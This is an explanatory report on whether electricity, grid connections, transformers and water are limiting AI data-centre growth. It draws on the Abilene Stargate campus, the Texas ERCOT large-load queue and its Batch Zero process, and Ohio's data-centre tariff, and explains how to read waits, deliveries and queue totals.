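# Power, grid and water limits on AI data centres: the indicators that show whether they are loosening

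## How power, equipment and water limit a data centre, and how to read an indicator

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It needs electricity, a connection to the grid or its own power plants, transformers and other heavy electrical equipment, and a way to remove heat, which often requires water. Any of these can take longer to secure than the building takes to construct. Utilities, regulators, manufacturers and researchers publish figures on these waits, and people who follow AI progress use them to judge whether the limits are loosening or tightening.

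Power is a particular concern because chips can't run without electricity and because larger projects have to be planned further ahead. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated the lead time, or the time from order to delivery, for each way of adding computing capacity. Renting chips took almost no time and buying them took about half a year. Building a data centre took one to two years, and building a very large one or a power plant took two to three.

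Grid work can take even longer. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 to 36 months for building a typical data centre with 5 to 10 years for the grid work. Its lead times range from 2 years in Mumbai and 2.5 in Dallas to 7 in Virginia and 10 in Amsterdam and Tokyo. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity, though this is still disputed.

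### Megawatts, and which megawatts

A watt measures the rate at which something uses or produces electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026).

Two different figures pass for a data centre's power. IT power is the power available to the computers alone. Total site power also covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

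total site power = IT power × peak PUE

Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes that a site's total power is 1.2 times the power for its computers at the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for everyone else. A site with 1 GW of total power would therefore have about 710 to 830 MW for its computers.

Epoch estimates that each of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, has 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of total power. For the whole campus, that makes 824 MW of IT power and 1,176 MW of total power. Reporters who call Abilene a 1.2 GW campus and researchers who list it at 824 MW are describing the same buildings. Comparing one site's IT power with another's total power makes the first site look about 30% too small. Both figures are capacities, and a site may draw much less at any given moment.

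### One campus from land to full operation

Abilene is a useful case because an unusual amount of its history is public. In December 2021, the city and county approved a campus by Lancium, an energy and infrastructure company, that would start at 200 MW and could grow beyond 1 GW (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2021). Land clearing for the present data centre buildings began almost two and a half years later.

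The slowest part of such a project usually begins with an application to the utility that owns the nearby transmission lines. The applicant here is a large load, an electricity user big enough to need its own grid study. In Texas the threshold is 75 MW at one site. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, had no central process for such users until March 2022, so Abilene's early steps followed older practice. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) covers the rules in force since December 2025:

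1. The developer gives the utility its peak demand, the date it wants power and a schedule for building up to the peak, and pays a fee. A Texas law of 2025 sets a minimum study fee of $100,000 and requires proof of control over the site and disclosure of applications to other Texas utilities, as INL (2025), the Idaho National Laboratory, reported.
2. The utility studies whether the new demand would overload lines or upset voltages, both in normal conditions and after a fault. ERCOT reviews the results. If another large project nearby becomes firm in the meantime, the utility may have to repeat the work, since many requests are for 1 GW or more and a single one can change the outcome.
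3. The developer signs the agreements, puts up financial security and tells the utility to proceed. If it has not done so within 180 days, ERCOT can begin to cancel the project.
4. The utility builds the connection, and in general it does not start before the previous step.
5. ERCOT checks its model of the site, the site's live data feeds and the stability of the system, then gives approval to energise. An energised site has a connection and permission to draw power, which does not mean that it runs at full demand.
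6. Demand rises in stages. Where a stage depends on a new line or transformer, the utility must get ERCOT's written approval before the customer draws more.

Other American utilities that have a full interconnection process follow roughly the same order. Thomas and Matevosyan (2026), in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, divided the process into seven phases and found all seven in only a minority of places.

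A substation between the high-voltage lines and the buildings uses transformers to lower the voltage. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, the contractor's own account, reports that work began on a 200 MW substation in May 2022 and on a second, 1 GW substation in the second quarter of 2025. The second needed five main transformers, and Mortenson could not get them all in time. It installed three temporary units, energised the whole substation by 10 March 2026 and planned to finish replacing the temporary units with permanent ones by October. The equipment shortage therefore had little effect on the energisation date, but it added the expense of finding and buying three temporary transformers.

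Permitting and construction went ahead at the same time. In 2024 the developer, Crusoe, obtained minor air permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reported that these permits require no public notice. A year later Crusoe applied for a major permit to add 41 turbines, and the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, issued a public notice for that application, *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*.

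Water was a minor constraint at Abilene. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) reports that each building takes one million gallons from the city's supply to fill a closed cooling loop, then about 12,600 gallons a year for maintenance. Air-cooled chillers remove the heat. According to Epoch, this tends to use more electricity than evaporative cooling, so a developer can partly relieve a water limit but will need more power.

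Land clearing for the first two buildings began at the end of May 2024. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first building was running by late September 2025, with 103 MW of IT power. The total reached 206 MW in December, 412 MW in late May 2026 and 618 MW by 10 September. That day, Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings. The last step, to 824 MW on 1 November, is Epoch's estimate.

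These dates show why a record should list energisation and operation separately. On 10 March 2026 the two substations together could pass about 1.2 GW. Six weeks later, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the campus still had only about 300 MW of total site power in operation. The substations were therefore not the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace. Unfinished buildings and missing chips are likelier causes of the gap, although a limit on the lines behind the substations would look the same from outside.

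| Step | Order | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Land and local approval | Before or alongside the grid application | Council decisions, press releases, tax agreements |
| Grid study, agreement, deposit | One after another, alongside permits and design | Totals for the whole queue; single projects when a company discloses them |
| Transformers and switchgear | Alongside the studies, if the buyer accepts the risk | Contractors' and manufacturers' accounts |
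| Air and water permits | Alongside the grid process | State and city files, with or without public notice |
| Buildings | Alongside substation work | Building records, satellite images |
| Energisation | After substation, studies and checks | Grid operators' totals, some company statements |
| Rise in demand | Last, over months or years | Company statements, estimates from images |

Outsiders can learn the most from the agreement and deposit, because they involve payment, but these steps are also among the hardest to see. Some are public only because a company chose to announce them. For instance, ENR, a construction trade journal, reported that Hut 8 has signed an agreement with the utility AEP Texas for a 1 GW campus, paid its contribution to the works and begun work on its substation.

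### What a queue implies about waiting

Applicants for a grid connection join a load queue, the list of large users asking to draw power. (Power plants asking to feed the grid have a separate one, the generation queue.) A simple formula, known as Little's law, connects the length of any queue with the time spent in it:

average wait = amount waiting ÷ amount served per year

A hypothetical region has 40 GW waiting and connects 5 GW each year, so the formula gives a wait of 40 ÷ 5 = 8 years. If 60% of the requested capacity is speculative and will never become data centres, only 16 GW is real, and the wait for a real project is 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 years.

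The result depends heavily on the speculative share, which nobody observes directly. At 30% the wait would be 5.6 years, and at 80% it would be 1.6 years. ERCOT's load queue held over 410 GW in March 2026, and Thomas and Matevosyan expect that many projects in such queues may never mature. They explain that some developers submit several applications for one facility as a hedge, because they struggle to work out how long a connection will take, what it will cost and what the technical rules require. Other projects do get built, but *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) lists customers who take their full power late or use less than they requested. Planners therefore discount requests before counting them in a forecast, according to a Berkeley Lab presentation (2026).

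The sum leaves out speculative requests, but utility staff still have to spend time processing them. Removing them could therefore raise the 5 GW a year as well as shorten the list.

The formula holds only in a steady state, when requests arrive about as fast as they leave and the queue stays roughly the same length. Load queues have been far from steady. If developers added another 40 GW to the example queue in one year, the formula's result would jump from 8 years to 16, even though no project had yet waited any longer. The formula also overstates the wait when connections speed up. If the region connected 5 GW in the first year, 6 in the second, 7 in the third and so on, it would clear the original 40 GW in about five and a half years.

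Kathryn Guerra, a former employee of the Texas environmental regulator, did the same calculation for its enforcement cases. The regulator had more than 1,400 open cases and had resolved 39 in the past year, so clearing them would take 35 years. Floodlight quoted the figure, and the regulator disputed what the low number of resolved cases meant. Such a number is best read as a measure of the current pace, because it works as a forecast only if the pace holds and no new cases are added.

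### Waits against deliveries

The wait for a connection, a turbine or a permit can shorten because supply has grown or because fewer people want to build data centres. Telling which has happened requires a second series, the amount delivered per year, such as gigawatts connected, turbines shipped or permits issued. The table starts with 16 GW of real projects in the invented region, 5 GW connected a year and a wait of 3.2 years, and shows four situations the region might be in some time later.

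| Wait | Deliveries | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rise | The limit is loosening | 14 GW waiting, 7 GW a year: 2 years |
| Falls | Fall | Demand is weaker | 8 GW waiting, 4 GW a year: 2 years |
| Rises | Rise | Demand is outgrowing supply | 35 GW waiting, 7 GW a year: 5 years |
| Rises | Fall | The limit is tightening | 20 GW waiting, 4 GW a year: 5 years |

A drop in the wait to two years fits both the first and second rows, and a rise in deliveries to 7 GW fits both the first and third, so neither figure alone shows which row applies. A change in supply moves waits and deliveries in opposite directions, while a change in demand moves them in the same direction. Prices and sales behave this way in an ordinary market, and here the wait partly takes the place of the price.

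A supplier with a long queue keeps working at full capacity after new orders stop, so weaker demand shortens waits well before it cuts deliveries. Until deliveries fall, the figures show shrinking waits and flat deliveries, and the test is inconclusive. Stricter entry rules can also make waits look shorter. When a grid operator raises its deposits and half the applicants leave, the calculated wait halves immediately, even if no real project connects any sooner. The measured time from application to energisation, where available, is therefore better evidence than a wait calculated by dividing one total by another.

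The two series must also refer to the same input in the same region, and a conclusion about one input does not apply to the others. If transformers became plentiful while grid studies slowed down, data centres would open no faster. *Transmission Planning with Large Loads* (2026), from ESIG, an association of power-system engineers, likewise advises planners to supplement queue data with other evidence on where and when the grid can serve new demand.

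### Leading and lagging indicators

Indicators are also harder to read because they change at different times. A leading indicator changes before the amount of working data-centre capacity does, and a lagging one changes with it or afterwards. At Abilene, the first local approval came 45 months before the first building ran, and land clearing came 16 months before. A finished roof is a later sign, and Epoch AI by default allows 150 days between that and operation. Oracle's statement in September 2026 that six buildings had been handed over to its customer was a lagging indicator, because it described capacity that already existed.

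Early signs are the most likely to mislead. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* gave mid-2026 as the expected completion of all eight buildings, but Epoch AI estimates November for the last two. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a completion date of 21 March 2026 for the third building, while Epoch dates its operation to about two months later. Some plans are dropped, as when OpenAI pulled out of a further expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

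How long a data centre takes to build depends on when the count starts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the campuses it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of total site power. By Epoch's dates, Abilene took about two and a half years from the start of construction and nearly five from the first local approval. A figure that starts at construction leaves out most of the time a developer spends waiting for the grid.

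Waiting times can also lag, even though they come from queues. If a project applied in 2022 and was energised in 2026, its wait partly reflects how crowded the grid was in 2022. The delivery date that a utility or factory quotes to a new customer today is more current, but the customer will not know for years whether it was accurate.

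## The Texas queue for large electricity users

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has the most fully published load queue. It sorts requests by how far they have progressed and reports the totals in most months. The total reached about 474 GW in June 2026, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres made up about 90% of it. That month, the large users ERCOT had already approved drew at most about 4 GW.

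### What the totals count

ERCOT gives each request one of five statuses, which Moorty defined in a set of ERCOT slides, *Co-Located Electricity Generation, Data Centers, and Opportunities for Flexibility*. The amounts below come from ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026.

| Status | Meaning | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No Studies Submitted | ERCOT lacks the information to begin a review, or has reviewed the capacity and not approved it | 321 GW |
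| Under ERCOT Review | ERCOT has the studies and is checking them | 93.7 GW |
| Planning Studies Approved | ERCOT has approved the required studies | 22 GW |
| Approved to Energize but Not Operational | The site may draw power, but ERCOT has not seen it operate | 3.2 GW |
| Observed Energized | The site has approval and is operating | 5.9 GW |

The April report uses a different label for the 22 GW, "Section 9.5 Requirements Met", which appears to mean the same stage. The five amounts add up to the report's total of 445.8 GW, so the headline figure for the queue included users that were already running.

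The name "No Studies Submitted" is misleading for some of the load in that category. If ERCOT approves 400 MW of a 1,000 MW request, the other 600 MW goes back into the category until someone finds a way to connect it or the customer cancels, so the category can grow without any new requests.

"Observed Energized" can overstate current demand because ERCOT adds up the highest demand that each site has ever reached. A site that once drew 200 MW and now draws 50 MW still counts as 200 MW. ERCOT's overview for June 2026 also gives a stricter measure, based on each site's highest demand within the month. By that measure, the approved users drew 3,966 MW, or 44% of the 8,926 MW they had permission to draw. Even this overstates their combined demand at any one moment, since the sites peak at different times. ERCOT's large users also include cryptocurrency mines and industrial plants, so the demand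 from AI data centres is probably lower still.

### From 63 GW to 474 GW

| Date of the count | Load queue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 63 GW |
| October 2025 | about 202 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| 9 December 2025 | over 233 GW |
| 26 March 2026 | about 410 GW |
| April 2026 | 445.8 GW |
| Early June 2026 | about 438 GW |
| Later in June 2026 | about 474 GW |

The queue's size at the end of 2024 is less certain than the table suggests. Utility Dive reported that the December 2025 total was almost 300% higher than a year earlier, which fits a starting figure of about 63 GW. But Moorty's slides give a rise of 130.6 GW, or 182%, in the ten months to October 2025, which implies about 72 GW. Henry's *Large Load Update* also gives just under 72 GW. With either starting figure, the queue had grown at least sixfold by June 2026.

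The queue grew unevenly. ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026) noted that cancellations had reduced the total slightly in February and early March. By 26 March it was about 410 GW, and RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) traced the increase to a wave of requests from one utility, Oncor. Utilities pass on their customers' requests, so a jump like this may show when the paperwork reached ERCOT rather than when companies decided they wanted the power.

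The apparent fall between April and early June may not be real either. If ERCOT left the 9.1 GW of already approved load out of the June figure, the comparable April total would be 436.7 GW, and the queue would have barely changed.

Vegas's *ERCOT Update* of 29 July (2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, labels the 474 GW figure "as of June 2026". The figure became widely known on 3 August, when the governor's office used it, but it is wrong to treat it as an August count and conclude that the queue grew by 36 GW over the summer.

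Another error is to confuse this list with the generation queue, which held 463 GW of proposed power plants and batteries at the end of June. DC Hub, a website of data-centre statistics, published and then withdrew a figure of 39%, which it got by dividing a load queue by a generation queue. The same division with ERCOT's June totals gives 102% (474 GW ÷ 463 GW). Neither percentage is a share, because the projects in one list are not part of the other. The ratio also does not show whether supply will cover demand, because many projects on both lists will never be built, and a solar farm produces a different amount of electricity from what a data centre of equal capacity uses.

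Approved capacity is the better figure to compare with the queue. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent dataset built from ERCOT's slides, lists 9,042 MW approved to energise and 3,883 MW observed operating in March 2026, and 8,926 MW and 3,966 MW in June. In about three months the queue grew by 64 GW, while approved capacity fell by 116 MW and observed demand rose by 83 MW. Three months is a short period for projects that take years, but these figures show no sign that connections were speeding up.

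### Speculative and duplicate requests

Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many of the Texas requests as "phantom" loads from large cloud companies comparing sites. If a developer applies for 1 GW at each of four sites and builds at one, the queue shows 4 GW until it withdraws the other three requests. None of ERCOT's five statuses distinguishes these duplicates from other requests.

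ERCOT's managers warn against relying on the total amount of power requested. Jeff Billo, the vice president responsible for interconnection, told the board in June 2026 that more than 300 GW of the requests had no studies, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. ERCOT had only minimal information about many of these projects.

One way to correct for this is to look at how earlier projects turned out. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT considered using a "realization rate", based on whether computing sites expected to energise by a given date had done so, but instead recommended counting only the projects that qualify for its new group study. A historical rate would have been based on projects that applied when the queue was much shorter, and there is little reason to expect 2026 requests to succeed at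 the same rate.

Signed contracts are stronger evidence than requests in the queue. Data Center Frontier reports that AEP Texas, one of the state's utilities, had contracts for 41 GW of additional demand through 2030, 88% of it from data centres. That is almost half of ERCOT's record demand. The utility's criteria include proof that the customer can pay, advance funding for construction, control of the site and disclosure of overlapping requests. AEP warns that the timing depends on whether the necessary resources are available, so the 41 GW may not all connect by 2030.

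### Senate Bill 6 and the change to group studies

The Texas legislature tried to discourage speculative requests with Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that introduced the minimum study fee and the site-control rule. The law also requires financial security for new lines. Developers must disclose "substantially similar" requests, but only those in Texas that they would drop if the current request succeeded. They need not disclose a similar request in Ohio, for example, so the rule exposes only some of the duplicates. The law also required the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, to decide which large loads may count in ERCOT's forecasts.

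ERCOT and the utilities studied requests one at a time and did not reserve capacity for projects that passed, a problem that better applications would not have solved. Suppose part of the grid has room for another 1,000 MW. Project A asks for 600 MW and passes. Project B then asks for 700 MW nearby, which invalidates A's result, so the utility has to study A again. When project C asks for 500 MW, the utility has to restudy both A and B. In *ERCOT Update*, a presentation to the state senate on 1 April, Vegas (2026) called this a "restudy loop" and warned that it could extend timelines by years. The loop got worse as the queue grew, because each new request could invalidate more finished studies.

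Batch Zero, the first group of large loads that ERCOT studies together, is meant to end the loop. ERCOT would put A, B and C into one model, share out the 1,000 MW and identify the lines needed to serve the other 800 MW. It would then reserve each project's share so that later applicants could not change it. The real study will give each project an amount of power for every year from 2028 to 2032, an estimate of what it must pay and a plan for new transmission lines.

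ERCOT's board adopted the rules on 2 June 2026 and the commission approved them on 18 June. ERCOT's explanation of that date divides projects into three classes:

- Base load has enough earlier study work or commitment behind it to keep the capacity it already has.
- Studied load has completed part of the process. It may receive all the power it asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later batch.
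- Excluded load has to wait for a later batch.

Developers can improve their chances by relying less on the grid. They can accept a flexible connection, which lets them use some grid capacity before all the new lines are ready but allows ERCOT to cut the site's demand automatically when nearby lines are overloaded. They can also generate power on site, which reduces the transmission capacity the site needs.

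To enter, studied loads also need to provide financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW project. Most applicants also had to submit a dynamic model, which simulates how the site will behave on the grid, by 10 July. ERCOT wants these models partly because data centres can disconnect suddenly when the voltage dips. In June, it found that four groups of large loads could together drop more than 3.2 GW of demand during a disturbance, according to Data Center Frontier. ERCOT had reviewed 290 models by 20 August and could accept only about 18% of them without corrections.

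### Who was eligible on 28 July

Vegas's *ERCOT Update* of 19 August (2026) gives a preliminary count of the projects eligible for Batch Zero. ERCOT calls studied load "allocated load" in this count. The last column below is capacity divided by the number of projects.

| Position on 28 July 2026 | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 433 MW |
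| Eligible, base or studied not yet decided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 898 MW |
| Not included: no dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW | 426 MW |
| Not included: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |
| Total | 688 | 498 GW | 724 MW |

The three eligible groups contain 326 projects totalling 204 GW, which matches ERCOT's "approximately 205 GW" after rounding. All five groups total 498 GW, 24 GW more than the 474 GW figure then being quoted. ERCOT does not explain the difference in its slides, but there are two likely causes. The 474 GW figure dates from June, and the queue had been growing by about 20 GW a month, which could have added much of the difference by 28 July. The eligibility count also includes sites that are already running, because the rules let them enter as base load. If the 474 GW figure left those sites out, they could account for up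 to about 9 GW of the difference.

Eligible capacity was surprisingly large, since only about 125 GW in the queue had got beyond "No Studies Submitted" in April. By late July, 225 GW had a qualifying study, including projects that then failed to send a dynamic model. Some developers probably hurried to finish their studies before the deadline. The Batch Zero rules also accept some earlier regional planning studies, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition of a qualifying study. Either way, the increase does not represent 100 GW of new grid capacity.

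On average, projects eligible as base load are about half as large as those with no qualifying study. Individual requests have become much larger as the queue has grown, but the projects closest to connecting are smaller.

It was hard to predict which projects would qualify. In June, *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reported that the analytics company Enverus expected 55 projects totalling 21.7 GW to enter Batch Zero. ERCOT's preliminary figure was more than nine times as large, partly because its count covered 688 projects and Enverus had looked at only 197. ERCOT could still disqualify many of the preliminarily eligible projects. Eligibility at this stage depended heavily on signed declarations, and ERCOT had yet to check most of the evidence behind them.

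### The audit and the pause

On 3 August 2026, four days before ERCOT was due to classify the projects, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the process. No data centre project was to move forward until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists the information he wanted on ownership, public subsidies, on-site power, water use and effects on neighbours. The same day, ERCOT postponed its classifications and stopped giving large data centres and cryptocurrency mines approval to energise.

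The projects closest to being affected were 17 due by the end of 2026 that had completed every ERCOT step except this approval, according to ERCOT's presentation to the commission on 20 August. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 MW over five years, compared with the 8,926 MW that ERCOT had approved in total by June. The pause did not apply to other kinds of large user, or to data centres between 25 and 75 MW. In April, 157 data centres and cryptocurrency mines of that size were waiting, totalling about 8.8 GW.

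Three days after the order, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reported a much larger estimate from BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, which warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion. Most of that load must have been at earlier stages, since only 6.6 GW was waiting for final approval in 2026. How much the audit delays those projects depends on whether the later steps also slip, and BloombergNEF made its estimate before ERCOT published a new timetable.

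The commission accepted a revised schedule on 20 August, letting ERCOT classify projects conditionally and include the conditional base loads in its quarterly stability assessments. A large load must go through one of these assessments before it can draw power from the grid. Without this exception, 6 projects with about 2 GW would have missed their planned dates in the first quarter of 2027. Another 17 projects with about 6.9 GW were at risk of missing their dates in the second quarter.

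ERCOT sent the conditional classifications to utilities on 3 September. Its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) explains how a developer could dispute the result but gives no totals. ERCOT then began two sets of questionnaires. One checks whether each project meets the rules for Batch Zero, and can involve purchase orders, building contracts and leases. A project that fails the check or does not answer loses its place. ERCOT also planned to inspect some of the sites due to energise soonest. The other questionnaire collects information for the governor on public money, water and local effects. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reported the scale of the survey and said ERCOT had also issued new estimates for Batch Zero.

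ERCOT planned to file a report on each set of answers on 10 December, before the commission's meeting on 17 December. At the start of December, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page had the questions, instructions and declaration forms but neither report. On 7 December, Focal News still expected the audit to come out that week (*ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact*, 2026). The public therefore had the preliminary count from July and the September estimates, but no findings on how many projects had passed.

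The Batch Zero study results are due on 9 April 2027. ERCOT had not asked to move that date when it presented its new timetable in August, but it said it did not yet know how the delay would affect the study. Developers are supposed to make their financial commitments by June 2027, and the final transmission plan should follow in the autumn. ERCOT expects to start taking applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027.

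### Forecasts built on the queue

The queue also feeds into ERCOT's demand forecasts. Its preliminary forecast in 2026 had peak demand reaching about 368 GW in 2032, including more than 250 GW from large loads. To rise from the 2023 record of 85.5 GW to 368 GW in six years, peak demand would have to grow by more than 27% a year. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) reported that ERCOT itself thought the large number of data-centre requests had made its recent forecasts wrong.

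Vistra, a large owner of power plants in Texas, has put annual demand growth at 4% to 6%. Over six years, that would raise demand from 85.5 GW to between 108 and 121 GW, about a third of ERCOT's preliminary figure. Vistra benefits when investors expect demand to rise, so its much lower forecast is more notable. But a modest forecast could also benefit Vistra by discouraging competitors from building plants.

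Recent demand is closer to Vistra's range. ERCOT's preliminary figures show that Texas used 4.7% more electricity in June 2026 than in June 2025, and that the month's peak rose by 6.9%, from 77.4 to 82.8 GW. Later in the summer, weekly average peaks exceeded a 2023 record for six weeks (DiGangi, 2026, *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*). Weather affects these figures, and a large group of data centres opening in 2027 or 2028 could still push growth well above 6%. The large loads in ERCOT's approval figures drew less than 4 GW in total in June, so they cannot account for the whole 5.4 GW increase in the peak.

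ERCOT's demand forecasts may soon fall because a rule that took effect in March 2026 limits which large loads they can count. Forecasts made after 2026 can include only those with a signed connection agreement that meets the commission's requirements. ERCOT also wants to delay its next long-term forecast until it knows the final list of base loads. That would delay its reliability assessment and may delay its December report on generating capacity.

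### If the queue shrinks

The queue is likely to become much shorter, and this could happen without any improvement in the grid. If ERCOT removed the 362 projects that failed to qualify for Batch Zero, the July total would fall 59%, from 498 to 204 GW. The December audit and the 2027 commitment deadline could remove more. Such falls would show that the old total overstated firm demand.

The queue could also shrink even if companies wanted just as many data centres. Some might have moved their plans to other states because of the pause, or divided a large project into sites below 75 MW. A developer that withdrew three duplicate requests and kept the fourth would still want as much power as before.

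Approvals over the next few months will be more useful evidence. The 17 projects held up by the pause and the 23 due in the first half of 2027 have a combined demand of about 15.4 GW. If all go ahead, ERCOT's approved total will rise from about 9 GW to more than 24 GW by the middle of 2027. That would be strong evidence that connections in Texas were speeding up, regardless of the queue's length. If approvals rose that far while observed demand stayed near 4 GW, the holdup would more likely be at the sites themselves, as it seems to have been at Abilene.

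The study results in April should measure the grid's limits more directly, because they will show how much of the requested power ERCOT can allocate each year. If the studied loads get most of their requested power in 2028, existing lines have more room than the queue suggested. If most of it arrives only in 2031 or 2032, transmission is still limiting them, even if the queue is much shorter by then.

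## Connection queues outside Texas and the effect of stricter entry rules

Most of the evidence on load queues outside Texas comes from quoted waiting times and from what happened after a utility or regulator changed its entry rules.

### Where the seven-year wait comes from

The most often quoted wait for a connection in the United States is seven years. *Large Load Reform*, a July 2026 CSIS analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, puts the wait in some regions at up to seven years but gives no source. Song and colleagues list the same number for Virginia. The most likely origin is a 2024 warning from Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, that new data centres needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years. If so, the number began as one utility's estimate of the longest wait its largest new customers would face, not as an average for Virginia or the country.

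An eight-year wait needs a further check, because it may apply to power plants rather than data centres. Most of Virginia is in the area run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, and power plants there wait in a separate generation queue.

Dominion's estimate and the single figures that Song and colleagues give for each place are not measured medians. The city figures are round numbers, precise enough to show that the wait is longer in Amsterdam (10 years) than in Mumbai (2 years), but not whether Amsterdam's wait has shortened by a year. A utility's estimate is more current, but the utility has some reason to be cautious because customers complain more about late power than about early power. A developer's account, like the one from Abilene, records something that happened, but only at one site.

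A measured median would be better, although it leaves out projects still waiting. Suppose five data centres apply in the same year. Three connect after 2, 3 and 4 years, and two are still waiting after 5. The median for the completed projects is 3 years, while the median for all five is 4. The completed-project median understates the wait even more in a fast-growing queue, because most applicants are recent and the only recent applicants already connected are those that connected quickly.

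### Ohio's large-load tariff

Ohio has unusually detailed before-and-after figures. AEP Ohio, a sister company of AEP Texas, had a moratorium on new data centres in central Ohio. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator ordered it to write separate terms for data centres. The regulator's notice, PUCO (2025), describes the order as adopting a settlement between the utility, the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. AEP Ohio had to lift the moratorium once the new terms were in place, according to WYSU's *AEP Ohio to adopt separate rates for data centers* (2025).

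Vorys, a law firm, summarised the main terms for its clients:

- **Minimum bill.** The customer pays demand charges each month on up to 85% of the capacity in its contract, even if it uses less. The previous minimum was 65%.
- **Collateral.** The customer must put up more security unless it has strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the amount required.
- **Ramp.** The customer has at most four years to build up to its full demand.
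- **Contract length.** The contract runs for at least eight years after the ramp ends.

A customer that uses the full ramp is therefore committed for 12 years. It also owes an exit fee if it leaves early (Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026).

The minimum bill makes it expensive to request more capacity than a site needs. A developer that contracts for 1,000 MW and never draws more than 500 MW would pay for 850 MW at the maximum rate, or 350 MW more than it uses. Under the old minimum it would have paid for 650 MW. Demand charges depend on megawatts of capacity, so a site can't reduce the minimum by running its computers for fewer hours, although AEP, the parent company, described the rule as a minimum payment for energy.

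AEP Ohio then asked developers which projects they still wanted to pursue.

| Stage | Capacity | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed before the tariff | Over 30,000 MW | 100% |
| Willing to pay for an engineering study | About 13,000 MW | At most 43% |
| Signed contracts by 12 February 2026 | 5,642 MW | At most 19% |

The well-known fall from 30 GW to 13 GW at AEP Ohio covers only the first step of the tariff process. More than 17 GW left before paying for a study, and about 7 GW more had dropped out by the time AEP Ohio counted signed contracts. The last row comes from a letter to the regulator, reported in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

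AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative and uncertain projects. This is plausible for much of the 17 GW, since a developer that won't pay for a study is unlikely to pay for a data centre. It is less obvious for the other 7 GW, because some of those developers may have had real projects but found better terms with another utility, or lacked the credit rating to avoid the collateral. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). These companies can afford to build, so the terms were costly for serious customers too. The Counsel, which represents households and signed the settlement, objected that the companies' alternative would have moved more of the cost onto residential bills.

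The figures count signed contracts, so they do not show that the remaining projects connected sooner. A customer that signed in early 2026 could take until about 2030 or later to reach full demand. The tariff did come with one clear improvement in access: 4,842 MW of the signed contracts are in central Ohio, where the moratorium had shut out new data centres. But the regulator could have ended the moratorium with looser terms, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the filtering.

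AEP Ohio's contracts with data centres total nearly 18 GW, much more than the 5,642 MW contracted under the tariff, so customers signed about 12 GW before it. Some of those earlier sites may already be running. The others need lines, substations and construction crews, as the new customers do, and removing 24 GW of proposals from the pipeline did not reduce that work.

### BloombergNEF's review of 17 markets

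BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (November 2026) compares rules like Ohio's across 17 markets. Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned it to look at how data centres could get cleaner power faster. It covers seven types of policy and separates those that improve the quality of applications from those that speed up the processing of mature applications.

| Policy type | How it works | Finding or example |
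|---|---|---|
| Maturity requirements | Applicants must meet basic criteria to enter | Simple and light, with minimal evidence of faster connections |
| Financial commitments | Applicants risk money through fees, deposits or minimum bills | Stronger evidence of success, with Ohio as the example |
| Competitive processes | Applicants compete for scarce grid capacity | Singapore, Spain and Germany |
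| Cluster studies | The operator studies many projects together | No evidence yet of a benefit from Batch Zero in Texas |
| Bring your own generation | The data centre adds new power plants to the grid to offset its demand | Can speed up access; the effect on emissions depends on the rules |
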